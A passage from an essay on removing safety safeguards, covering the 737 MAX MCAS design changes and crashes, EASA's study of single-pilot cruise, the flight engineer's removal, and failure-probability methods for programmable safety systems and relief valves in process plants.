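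The rules were less demanding about design errors. They required a strict development process for software and hardware, but did not clearly require an aircraft to survive an error that the process had missed. Airbus estimated that its process was good enough to meet the safety target, but still added the second type of computer. AECL, by contrast, had left design errors out of its analysis.

The service record supports Airbus's decision. According to Airbus's *Accident Rates*, airliners with fly-by-wire and envelope protection had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025. Their rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight was 91% lower than the previous generation's, and they had no such accidents in the last decade. These are the manufacturer's own figures, and Airbus credits the improvement to envelope protection. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in many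 other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing the cables. But with a rate this low, a mechanical backup could have prevented few crashes.

### How MCAS lost its limits

Boeing took a different approach with the 737. Regulators first certified the aircraft in 1967, and in March 2017 they approved the MAX, a new version with larger engines. Tests during development showed that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. Without a correction, the MAX might not have met the regulations on handling.

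The correction was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. Boeing changed the design of MCAS during development, removing or weakening several protections.

The first safeguard Boeing removed was MCAS's second trigger. Boeing originally intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and it acted only when both the angle of attack and the load factor, the force that presses people into their seats in such a turn, were high. Flight tests then revealed poor behaviour near the stall at low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from NASA and the aviation authorities of ten countries and regions, records that Boeing extended MCAS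 to low speeds and to flight at 1 g, the load factor of ordinary level flight. Requiring a high load factor would have kept MCAS from working in those conditions, and Boeing dropped the requirement.

Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, since a tail has less effect at low speed. The limit had been about 0.6 degrees and became 2.5 degrees, a figure that AirInsight quotes from the conclusions of the Indonesian accident investigators. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees a second. If triggered by mistake, the early version would have stopped by itself after just over two seconds, while the later version would have run for more than nine seconds and moved the stabiliser about four times as far.

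The 2.5-degree limit also applied only to each activation. If the pilot used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up and MCAS still received a high angle-of-attack reading, it would push the nose down again five seconds later, and it could repeat this any number of times.

The aircraft had two vanes to measure the angle of attack, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one at a time. MCAS originally also required a second, unrelated measurement, a high load factor, so a broken vane alone could not have activated it in ordinary flight. Boeing later removed that requirement, which made the vane a single point of failure.

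The last of these protections was in the control column. On earlier 737s, if the stabiliser began to push the nose down on its own, a pilot who pulled back on the column tripped a switch that stopped it. Pilots naturally pull back when the nose drops, so this cutout worked even if they had not diagnosed the fault. But pilots also pull back to reach a high angle of attack, so MCAS had to keep working while they pulled, and Boeing kept the cutout from stopping it.

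MCAS could not have done its new job unless Boeing dropped the trigger, raised the limit and bypassed the cutout. Its reliance on a single sensor is harder to excuse, because the aircraft already had a second one, and comparing the two would not have stopped MCAS from doing anything Boeing wanted.

### The pilot as the remaining safeguard

With these protections gone, the pilots had to stop any false activation themselves. Boeing assumed that they would respond correctly within four seconds, by which time MCAS would have moved the stabiliser a little over one degree. Pilots should have been able to overcome that easily. Boeing therefore rated a false activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, the second mildest of four classes. This class covers failures that reduce control or add to the crew's workload.

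The hazard rating determined how much protection the equipment needed. If Boeing had rated the hazard catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have applied, and one sensor would not have been enough. In effect, Boeing could use one sensor because it expected a pilot to react in four seconds.

That number had a weak basis. US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance tells test pilots to allow one second to recognise a failure and then wait three more before acting, so that a test does not make the aircraft look safer than it is. Manufacturers had come to use the number to predict how airline pilots would behave, although test pilots, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight, know which failure is coming and what to do about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the prediction. The three seconds dated from decades earlier, when crews watched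 their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots found that they took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator. According to the NTSB, it made the simulated stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the fault that might cause this. The pilots felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn, with no other warnings. On a real aircraft, a faulty vane would also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by shaking the column, and produce false speed and altitude readings on one side. The crew would have to work out which of several problems to deal with first, a difficulty the test left out.

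The same broken vane that made MCAS push the nose down also made the pilots less able to stop it, but Boeing tested the pilots as if the two effects were independent. In the formula for harm per use, β stands for this dependence.

The safety analysis also relied on a questionable estimate of how often the aircraft would be in less usual parts of the flight envelope. Boeing classed a false activation there as "hazardous", a rating that allows a probability of no more than one in 10 million. It met this limit partly by assuming a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in that part of the envelope, which allowed the system itself to fail as often as once in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one in 1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests, and that manufacturers did not normally use it to show that a system was safe enough.

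### Why nobody caught the assumption

Boeing reassessed the hazard when it extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016. Its pilots flew the new version in a motion simulator, and the company concluded that the hazard rating did not need to change. But it kept the same assumptions about how pilots would respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not adequately reviewed or validated these assumptions as the design changed, had not consistently updated its safety assessments, and had not identified the extra work MCAS might create for the crew.

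The certification rules made the problem harder to see. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the manufacturer assesses what it has changed and whatever the change affects. Boeing had not altered the angle-of-attack vanes, and MCAS did not affect them, so the review did not cover them. The rules did not require Boeing to assess how the vanes affected MCAS. AECL had similarly reused Therac-20 routines whose safety had depended on that machine's hardware.

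Boeing had also given information about MCAS piecemeal to separate groups at the FAA, and few people there understood the whole function. The panel thought a fully informed FAA would probably have asked for a special analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, to change how heavy the column felt. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that the column moves. The FAA had delegated many of its approvals to Boeing staff, and the panel heard of signs that some of those staff were under undue pressure.

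Pilots were the main safeguard against a fault in MCAS, but they did not know the system existed. During certification, Boeing and the FAA had agreed to remove the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual. As a result, the FAA board that assesses training needs was not fully aware of the function either.

### Three flights with a broken sensor

On 28 October 2018, the left vane of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high. The stick shaker started at take-off and continued for the whole flight. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and did so again each time they corrected it. The captain eventually turned off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. He turned it back on, saw the problem return at once, and switched it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

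The pilots had to act as the safeguard, and they did. But according to the NTSB, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed, altitude and control-feel warnings but not about the stabiliser. The pilots had contained a dangerous fault well enough that it looked like an ordinary maintenance problem, as the blown fuses had on the Therac-20, and the aircraft flew again the next day.

A new crew took off with the same fault. MCAS activated more than twenty times in about six minutes, and for most of that time the pilots corrected every movement with their trim switches. They did not fully correct the last few, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

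Nine days later the FAA told airlines how a false sensor reading could drive the nose down, and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, the left vane's reading on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The captain corrected the first movement only in part and the second completely, so the aircraft was still out of balance when the crew used the cutout switches. They had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.

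With the electric motor off, the crew could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force as speed and the size of the imbalance increase. About half a minute before impact, the recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the crew had turned the motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

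Of the three crews known to have faced the fault, one kept control. If crews failed once in a hundred such emergencies, the chance of at least two failures in three would be about one in 3,400. If they failed one time in ten, as HSE assumes for an operator in a well-designed plant, the chance would be about 3%. Three cases is a tiny sample, and two involved the same aircraft, but they are hard to reconcile with the assumption that pilots would respond immediately and correctly.

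### What the redesign restored

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and allowed it to return to service in November 2020. The agency's review of the redesign listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second (FAA, 2021). Its deputy head had earlier described the main remedies for both to Congress (Shepardson, 2019). MCAS would not operate if the two sensors' readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and it would operate only once unless the problem had been "completely resolved".

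| Before the crashes | After the redesign |
|---|---|
| MCAS read one vane | MCAS compares both and stays off if they disagree |
| It could activate again every time the pilot corrected it | It activates once for each genuine rise in the angle of attack |
| Repeated activations could overpower the column | Pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the column alone |
| One flight control computer could send a faulty trim command unchecked | The two computers cross-check each other's commands |
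| Manuals did not mention MCAS | Manuals describe it, and pilots train for its failure in a simulator |

The redesign did not bring back the load-factor trigger, because MCAS still had to work in level flight. The second vane now provides a similar check on the first, though a less independent one. Two vanes of the same design might ice up or break in the same way, and if they gave the same wrong reading, comparing them would not reveal the error. The limits on repetition and total movement would still protect the aircraft, because they apply whether or not the readings are correct.

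### Whether misplaced trust in software was to blame

A reasonable objection is that this case should not be grouped with the Therac-25. The Therac-25's code had bugs, while MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a high angle-of-attack reading, as Boeing had specified. On this view, the requirements and the assumptions about pilots were wrong, but nobody trusted the code too much.

The official reports largely support this account of the facts. The NTSB directed its recommendations at the assumptions about pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review used MCAS to illustrate the risk of errors in requirements and design. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes a wider conclusion by the committee's majority staff, who blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's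 engineers, a lack of transparency by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". None of these failings was a coding error, which is consistent with Leveson's observation that in almost all software accidents the program met its specification.

Boeing misplaced its trust mostly in the pilots, and the objection is right that a long record of reliable software was not why it removed the protections. But the missing safeguards mattered as much as those missing from the Therac-25. Comparing the two vanes' readings would have stopped MCAS on all three flights. A working column cutout would have done so too, at least for as long as the pilot kept pulling back on the column.

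Airbus's secondary computers offer some protection against this kind of error because they have a separate specification. A second computer running the MCAS specification would have read the same vane and also pushed the nose down, even if another team had programmed it carefully.

The objection also affects what evidence an owner should ask for when the remaining safeguard is a person. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that no method existed to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB suspected that better methods had appeared by 2019, but found that certification still did not require them. It recommended that the FAA develop validated ways to test assumptions about pilots, and that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could set off. For MCAS, this would have meant putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, simulating the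 failure of one vane without telling them, and timing how long they took to reach the cutout switches.

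## The second pilot: a removal that Europe's regulator did not accept

Boeing relied on the 737 MAX's two pilots to contain a fault in MCAS. Some aircraft manufacturers now want to let one of an airliner's two pilots sleep during cruise while the other flies alone, and they argue that cockpit automation makes this feasible. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study, which ended in June 2025, and concluded that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. That standard requires an arrangement with a safeguard removed to be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

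### One pilot awake

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the proposal, formally called extended minimum-crew operations. Once the aircraft is cruising on autopilot, with no significant faults and no bad weather expected, the pilots brief each other and one goes to rest for up to two and a half hours, including the time needed to wake up properly. If the pilot at the controls becomes too busy or faces a difficult decision, he or she wakes the other. The manufacturers also promise new equipment, including a system that detects when the lone pilot is incapacitated.

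European rules already allow a similar practice called "controlled rest", in which one pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and then has 20 minutes to wake up before taking control. Under the proposal, one pilot would fly alone for about three times as long, and this would be a planned part of the flight.

Flying the whole trip with one pilot is a more radical idea, which EASA treats as a possible later stage. A pilot flying alone during cruise while a colleague sleeps can still wake that colleague, although help would come slowly. On a single-pilot flight there is nobody to wake, and the pilot is also alone for take-off and landing, when the aircraft is close to the ground and an automatic system would have to take over almost instantly. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) examine this version separately in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification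 for SiPOs*.

### How the researchers studied it

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the study, with the German Aerospace Centre and other partners. The researchers described how two pilots handle about two dozen situations, such as an engine failure, a fuel leak, a sick passenger or a change of route. They then asked what would change in each if one pilot were asleep, and whether equipment or procedures could make up the difference. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. They mostly listed unsolved problems and did not estimate how many more accidents the change would cause.

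In the larger experiment, reported in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator. In one, a passenger's illness came and went before becoming a heart attack. In the other, the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems. The captain waited outside the simulator, awake, until the other pilot called, and then had to observe for 15 minutes to represent the time a person needs to recover after waking.

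The second experiment tested real sleep. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) had hoped for ten crews but recruited only five in ten months, according to *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*. The pilots arrived at an A320 simulator at three in the morning, after less than four hours' sleep on average. Two crews had the full rest period. For the other three, the researchers simulated the closure of the destination airport after 67 minutes, which required the captain to wake the first officer, and an engine fire three minutes later.

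Neither experiment was large enough to measure a difference in safety. The A350 trials also had no comparison group of crews who stayed together throughout, so they can't show that lone pilots make more mistakes. They are more useful for showing how the arrangement might fail.

### Five things a sleeping pilot cannot do

**If one pilot collapses, the other must notice and take over.** The report on single-pilot flights cites US accident data for 1980 to 1989, which include 51 such events on scheduled airline flights. The other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. By the rule of three, no failures in 51 events supports a miss rate below about 6%. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 events and 32 deaths, all of them on flights with a single pilot.

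Less obvious impairment is probably much more common. European pilots in one survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, though the survey did not define it and the answers include severe tiredness. In an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten et al. found no instrument that could match a human colleague. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but if the pilot fell ill at a random moment, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

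**Keeping the other pilot awake.** Four of the five lone pilots in the A320 simulator reported high levels of fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They had started the day tired and could not have coffee, which probably made the fatigue worse. Some also moved about less and called the cabin less often to avoid waking their colleague. However, a second pilot does not guarantee alertness. Many survey respondents had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so, and a night flight can tire both pilots at once.

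A pilot woken in an emergency may not be able to act immediately, because people think poorly just after waking. This state, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. In the simulator, crews with a newly woken pilot took the urgent steps against an engine fire about as quickly as the others, but one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, and the captain had to do both jobs. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

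A waiting period is also hard to enforce. In 11 of the 18 A350 runs, the returning captain began helping before the 15 minutes were up. These captains had not been asleep, but a sleepy one might do the same, since people are bad at judging how impaired they are after waking.

**Checking the other pilot's work.** In 8 of the 18 A350 runs, the lone pilot chose a new destination without waiting for the captain to return and recover, and in four of those the crew later changed it. One pilot turned towards Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and discovered the mistake only when he explained his decision to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot while dealing with the hydraulic failure, and noticed because an alarm sounded. Explaining a decision to someone else exposed errors that the lone pilot had missed. A second pilot does not catch everything, though,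 and one returning captain also chose Lisbon at first after missing a notice about it. The researchers expect software to take over some predictable checks, but found no substitute for the rest.

**A second pilot allows the other to leave the seat.** Healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average, and a lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for longer than that. If the lone pilot could not wait, the only other pilot available to take over might still be half asleep.

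These problems all arise because the proposal changes the second pilot's role. A pilot in the next seat is an independent safeguard who can speak up unprompted, but a sleeping pilot can help only after the lone pilot notices a problem or an alarm goes off.

The A350 trials show how this dependence can delay help. When a hydraulic warning sounded, all nine lone pilots woke the captain within about three minutes, as the procedure required. The pilots had to judge for themselves whether to wake the captain for a sick passenger. Four called after the first or second report from the cabin, while five waited for the fourth, when a doctor asked for an immediate landing. Several first officers said they would be reluctant to wake a captain without good reason, and the pilots thought more experienced colleagues would wait longer.

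### Who has to prove what

EASA's standard for any new rule is "at least an equivalent level of safety" to that of today's crews, so whoever wants to remove the second pilot has to supply the evidence. If nobody knows how often a lone pilot would miss a serious error, the second pilot stays. Given the same uncertainty, the unions would probably lose if they had to prove that the change was dangerous, because results from 14 simulator crews could not prove it.

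Rutten and colleagues write several times that they could not estimate how well the new systems would work because the manufacturers had given no details. They concluded that regulators cannot assume equivalence until somebody describes clear solutions. AECL, by contrast, had in effect counted unknown programming errors as zero risk in its fault tree.

The study judged the manufacturers' proposal using today's cockpits, so EASA's conclusion does not mean that one pilot can never be enough. The manufacturers could fairly object that they had always said new equipment would be necessary. But an unfinished monitoring system cannot do the job of a second pilot, and a regulator can hardly rely on equipment it has not been able to assess.

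A better objection is that the researchers applied the test too strictly. EASA defines equivalence as an overall level of safety, so a loss in one part of the flight could be made up elsewhere. A pilot who has slept for 99 minutes, the average in the two full-length A320 rest periods, might land the aircraft more safely at the end of a long night. The researchers mostly looked for an equivalent in each situation separately, and said they could not tell whether pilots would be better rested overall. If the benefit is large, the test could delay an improvement, but the manufacturers would still have to measure the benefit.

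EASA's answer is to introduce the new technology while both pilots remain at the controls. This allows parallel running, which means operating the new system alongside the old safeguard and recording every disagreement between them. For example, an airline could log each time a monitor and one pilot disagreed about whether the other pilot was drowsy.

This would work much better for common problems than for rare ones. By the rule of three, an airline would need about 300 cases without a miss to show that a monitor misses fewer than one in a hundred. At two cases of subtle impairment per 1,000 flight hours, it would collect that many in 150,000 hours. Sudden and complete incapacitation has a probability of about one in a million among pilots aged 55 to 65. If that is a rate per flight hour, collecting 300 cases would take 300 million hours. Manufacturers would have to rely on staged collapses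 instead, and show that the monitor responds to an actor as it would to a sick pilot.

### What each side stands to gain

The manufacturers argue that aircraft systems have become more resilient and better at supporting pilots, and that further equipment, training and procedures can cover the remaining risks. Cruise is also usually quiet. In the A350 trials, the lone pilots' median rating for mental demand was 3 out of 10 when they dealt with the sick passenger. It rose to 7.9 when they dealt with the hydraulic failures, which two pilots gave the maximum rating.

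The proposal is also meant to save money. Airlines put extra pilots on long flights so that the crew can take turns to rest, and an aircraft that needs fewer of them would be easier to sell. But according to the final report, the saving would probably be small unless regulators also let the two pilots work longer hours, and there was no sign that they planned to. Longer hours would also add a risk. If a flight could legally reach its destination only because each pilot had slept, waking one early might force the crew to land somewhere else. Pilots in the trials worried that this would discourage them from calling for help.

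The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, accuses the industry of wanting fewer pilots and longer duty hours "at zero cost". The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign in December 2026. The ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes Jason Ambrosi, president of the US-based Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), who argues that two pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency and can take over from each other. The study supports all three points.

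AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* notes that the unions also have jobs to protect. This doesn't make their safety argument wrong, but it affects how they would respond to better evidence. A 2024 resolution commits the ITF to oppose any future cut in crew requirements, apparently whatever the evidence. EASA's test is hard, but a manufacturer could pass it.

### The flight engineer

Airlines have removed a member of the cockpit crew before. Many large jets of the 1960s and 1970s carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots and managed the fuel, electrical, hydraulic and air systems. Around 1980, manufacturers designed new airliners that automated much of this work. The pilots' union, ALPA, wanted to keep a third person in the cockpit and threatened to strike. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute, and the union agreed to accept its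 findings.

The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement reported that July. It concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of aircraft, including the Boeing 757 and 767, and that safety did not justify adding a third person to the DC-9-80, a smaller jet that regulators had already approved for two. Besides studying workload and cockpit design, the task force could compare accident records, because airlines had flown the DC-9 and the 737 with two pilots since the 1960s. It found no sign that jets with three crew members were safer.

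That was much better evidence than the manufacturers have for single-pilot cruise, because it came from aircraft that had already flown for years without a flight engineer to mask the two pilots' errors. The comparison was imperfect because the two groups of aircraft differed in size and routes. The closest equivalent today would be a record of what happens during controlled rest, including how often the lone pilot needs help and how long it takes to arrive.

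Boeing changed the 767 to a two-pilot cockpit before delivering the first one to an airline, and by 1989 airlines were flying a two-pilot version of the 747. Fatal accident rates continued to fall over the following decades. Better warning systems, engines and training contributed to the decline, so it does not prove that the flight engineer had no value, but it makes it unlikely that removing the position greatly reduced safety.

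The change caused trouble at first. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 ran out of fuel in mid-flight because ground staff and pilots had used the wrong conversion factor to calculate its fuel load. On the airline's older aircraft, checking the fuel had been the flight engineer's job, and a public inquiry found that Air Canada had not clearly reassigned it. The pilots glided to a former air base at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone survived.

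Removing the engineer still left two pilots who could check each other, and either could take over if the other fell ill. Single-pilot cruise would leave only one person awake, so the safety record of two-pilot crews is weak evidence of how safe that would be.

### The rules in late 2026

European rules still require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner, with exceptions such as controlled rest. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that in January 2025, before the study had ended, EASA put off its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. Instead of writing rules for single-pilot cruise, the agency has made the question part of its work on a "smart cockpit", with equipment to monitor pilots and reduce their workload. AVweb notes that manufacturers were already developing the technology EASA considers missing, so the effect on their plans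 is unclear. In its *Addendum to EPAS Vol I (2023-2025)*, EASA promised a fully revised European safety plan towards the end of 2026, to apply from 2027.

In September 2026 the US regulator, the FAA, ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain small Cessna Citation jets, as Comoglio (2026) reports in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. The decision restores the second pilot and affects about 1,250 aircraft.

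## Process plants: programmable safety systems in place of relays and relief valves

Chemical engineers have a method for comparing one safeguard with another, whereas EASA had no accepted way to calculate whether new equipment could do a second pilot's job. The method is set out mainly in IEC 61508 and its companion for process plants, IEC 61511. Engineers have used it in replacing hardwired relays with computers and, on some vessels, relief valves with instruments. Unlike AECL, they kept a safeguard outside the control software, but the new safeguard runs on its own software. In 2017 intruders put malicious code into one of these safety systems at a plant in Saudi Arabia.

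### Four layers around a pressure vessel

The pressure in a heated vessel can rise too far. The control system normally keeps it steady by adjusting the heat and the flow. If that fails, an alarm prompts an operator to act. If the pressure keeps climbing, a separate shutdown system cuts the heat or the feed. IEC 61511 calls this a safety instrumented system, and it consists of sensors, a controller, and the valves or switches it operates. The last layer is a relief valve, which a spring holds closed until the pressure forces it open and some of the contents escape.

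Suppose the control system loses control of the pressure once every 10 years, the operator misses one alarm in 10, and the shutdown system and relief valve each fail one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the vessel exceeds its safe pressure once every million years. Without the relief valve, it would do so once every 10,000 years.

The layers are often less independent than that. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) let the control and shutdown systems share equipment that rarely fails, and noted that companies often consider sharing sensors and valves. If the control system, the alarm and the shutdown system all relied on one pressure sensor, and it stuck at a low reading, all three would fail together. The relief valve would still open, because it responds directly to the pressure.

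### From relays to programmable controllers

A relay is a switch that opens or closes when current flows through a coil. Engineers can wire relays together to build simple logic, such as a circuit that lets a press run only while its guard is shut. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, does the same job with a program. Engineers can change the program from a laptop, but to change relay logic they have to rewire the cabinet.

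American rules for factory machines show how regulators and engineers came to accept PLCs for safety. NFPA 79, an electrical standard from the National Fire Protection Association, distinguishes a Category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, from a Category 1 stop, which uses the power to bring the machine to rest and then cuts it. The 1997 edition required a Category 0 emergency stop to have "only hardwired electromechanical components" (NFPA 1997). The stop could not depend on electronic logic, software or commands sent over a network, so it had to work without a PLC even if one ran the whole machine.

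The 2002 edition kept the requirement and added an exception, reproduced in *lets talk e stops*, a thread on a forum for controls engineers. The exception allowed electronic logic and networks if they met certain other clauses and had a product listing for emergency stops. An electromechanical device still had to make the final break in the power.

That last device physically breaks the circuit when the controller commands a stop, but if a programming error prevents that command, the power stays on. Protection against such an error has to come from the controller's own design. Unlike an ordinary PLC, a safety PLC has test points throughout its circuits, several devices that can each interrupt an output, and a power supply that fails in a predictable way.

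Engineers had earlier distrusted safety software because the tools for tracking its versions and limiting who could edit it were not good enough, according to Control Design's *Machine Safety Update*. Control Design's *NFPA 79* (2003) reports that few American machine builders had switched a year after the change. Supporters liked the simpler wiring and quicker fault-finding, but many customers still specified relays. Tom Tomack, an engineering manager at a packaging-machine company, thought relays were more secure because there was "no external means of changing" them. He said a PLC was easier to modify, so unauthorised changes were more likely. The new rules also let designers put the emergency-stop device itself on a safety network, as a member of the NFPA committee explains in Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006).

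Engineers also use programmable safeguards in chemical processes, which NFPA 79 does not govern. According to Siemens, which sells control equipment, industrial burners traditionally had their safeguards in a relay system, PLC or safety PLC separate from the main control system. On simpler burners, one system may now handle both control and safeguards.

### How to calculate a failure probability

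IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 assign a safety function that acts on rare demands a safety integrity level (SIL) based on its average probability of failure on demand. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 also set a minimum number of faults that the sensors and valves had to tolerate.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Sensor or valve faults to tolerate (2003 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0 |
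| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Special rules |

The IEC added the minimum requirement for fault tolerance because designers make many assumptions and often don't know the true failure rates. A company could use a system that tolerated one fewer fault if it chose simple devices with a good service record and protected their settings.

Suppose a shutdown function suffers a hidden dangerous failure about once in 100 years, and a technician tests it every year. Just after a test, the chance that it has failed is close to zero. Just before the next test, the chance is about 1%. The average is half of that:

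average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2 = 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005

Here λ is the yearly rate of hidden dangerous failures and T is the time between tests in years. The function would fail one demand in 200, which is within SIL 2. If the owner tested it only every four years, the same equipment would fail one demand in 50 and drop to SIL 1. The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that repairs follow at once, so careless testing makes the real failure rate higher.

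Suppose the owner installs two such functions, either of which can stop the process. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed at time t after a test is (λt)². Its average over the year is (λT)²/3, or about 0.000033. That is about one failure in 30,000 demands, which appears to be good enough for SIL 4.

But if 10% of the failures disable both functions at once, the calculation becomes

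βλT/2 + [(1 − β)λT]²/3 = 0.0005 + 0.000027 ≈ 0.00053

where β is the shared fraction. The pair fails one demand in about 1,900, which is within SIL 3. Duplication has made the function between nine and ten times as reliable, not 150 times. Adding a third identical copy would barely help, because the shared failures alone would still defeat one demand in 2,000.

This arithmetic covers random hardware failures, not programming mistakes, which a yearly test with the same inputs will probably miss every time. ABB points out that the probability is only part of the evidence for a SIL. A company must also justify the system's architecture and its "systematic capability", which concerns how well the design process prevents such mistakes.

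### What else the standards ask for

Under IEC's 2003 edition, a company could use a component's service record as evidence, but a long record alone was not enough. The company also had to consider the manufacturer's quality management and show that the component had performed well in similar conditions. For general-purpose safety controllers, such a record could support a function only up to SIL 2. The company had to identify any difference between the old use and the new one, then show by analysis or testing that design faults were still unlikely to matter. AECL made no such comparison when it reused routines from the Therac-20.

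To qualify for SIL 2 in this way, a controller also had to pass documented tests with deliberately inserted faults. It could not use artificial intelligence or reconfigure itself while running. A test result is hard to rely on a year later if the controller's behaviour may have changed since.

The standard also covers periods when a safeguard is out of action. If a test reveals a dangerous fault in a shutdown function that has no spare, the company must bring the process to a safe state or repair the fault within the repair time it assumed in its calculation. During the repair, other measures must reduce the risk at least as much as the working function did. The idea of an equivalent level of safety therefore applies even to a removal that may last only a day.

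### Instruments instead of a relief valve

Relief valves do not suit every vessel. Corrosive or sticky contents can plug them, according to a bulletin summary on GlobalSpec, an engineering reference site. Some chemical reactions run away too violently for a vent of reasonable size, and some contents are too toxic to release. For years, companies used instruments instead in such cases, without consistent rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) first published rules for this in 1996 and added them to its main pressure-vessel code in 2008.

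An owner can leave out the relief valve if nothing could push the pressure above the vessel's limit. For example, a pump may be too weak to do so even with the vessel's outlet blocked. Process Improvement Institute's *Applying ASME Section VIII UG-140 Code Case 2211-1 Reasoning to Exempting from Fire Case PSV Requirement* (2026) uses this kind of argument for a vessel at a large methanol plant in Jubail, Saudi Arabia. The consultants argue that the vessel's design protects it in an external fire, so it needs no relief valve for that case, and their argument doesn't depend on any software working.

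If the pressure could go higher, the owner may rely on instruments, alone or with a smaller relief valve, but must show much more. The relief-system engineer Henry, in *Vessel Overpressure Protection Using System Design*, sets out the conditions:

- A team that includes operating staff identifies every credible cause of overpressure.
- The team shows that no credible event would take the pressure above 116% of the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure, corrected for temperature.
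- It identifies the independent protections and analyses how reliable the instruments are.
- The person in charge of the vessel signs the results, and local authorities may have to approve them.

The word "credible" matters because reliable instruments can make an event so rare that it no longer counts as credible. Guidance from the Welding Research Council sets the threshold at once in 10,000 years, and some companies use once in 100,000 years for catastrophic events. Suppose that once every 10 years, the pressure in a vessel rises too fast for an operator to intervene. With the single shutdown function from the example, the vessel would exceed its pressure limit once in 2,000 years, which meets neither threshold. With the duplicated pair, it would do so once in about 19,000 years, which meets the ordinary threshold but not the stricter one. An engineer who left out common-cause failures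 would calculate once in 300,000 years and wrongly conclude that the pair met both.

Whatever the calculations show, the American Petroleum Institute (API) also says that instruments should not replace a properly sized relief valve unless the valve is "impractical". When engineers size a relief valve, API tells them to assume that ordinary control valves will not respond in a way that helps. It expects most instrumented replacements to need SIL 2 or SIL 3, and insists that the owner test them as often as the calculation assumed. A site without the staff to do this should choose another design.

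Henry warns against using the rules to remove a valve that would work, even when a risk calculation seems to allow it. Instruments usually cost more than a relief valve once testing is included, so owners have less reason to switch than AECL had to leave out interlocks. But API's examples of where a valve may be impractical include reducing the number or size of relief vents. That could cover many projects, and a large vent system is expensive. Henry's example in *Overpressure by Design* is the digesters that paper mills use to cook wood into pulp. Their relief valves are not always big enough for every possible event, and instruments are often installed to prevent the events the valves can't handle.

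### What programmable systems do better

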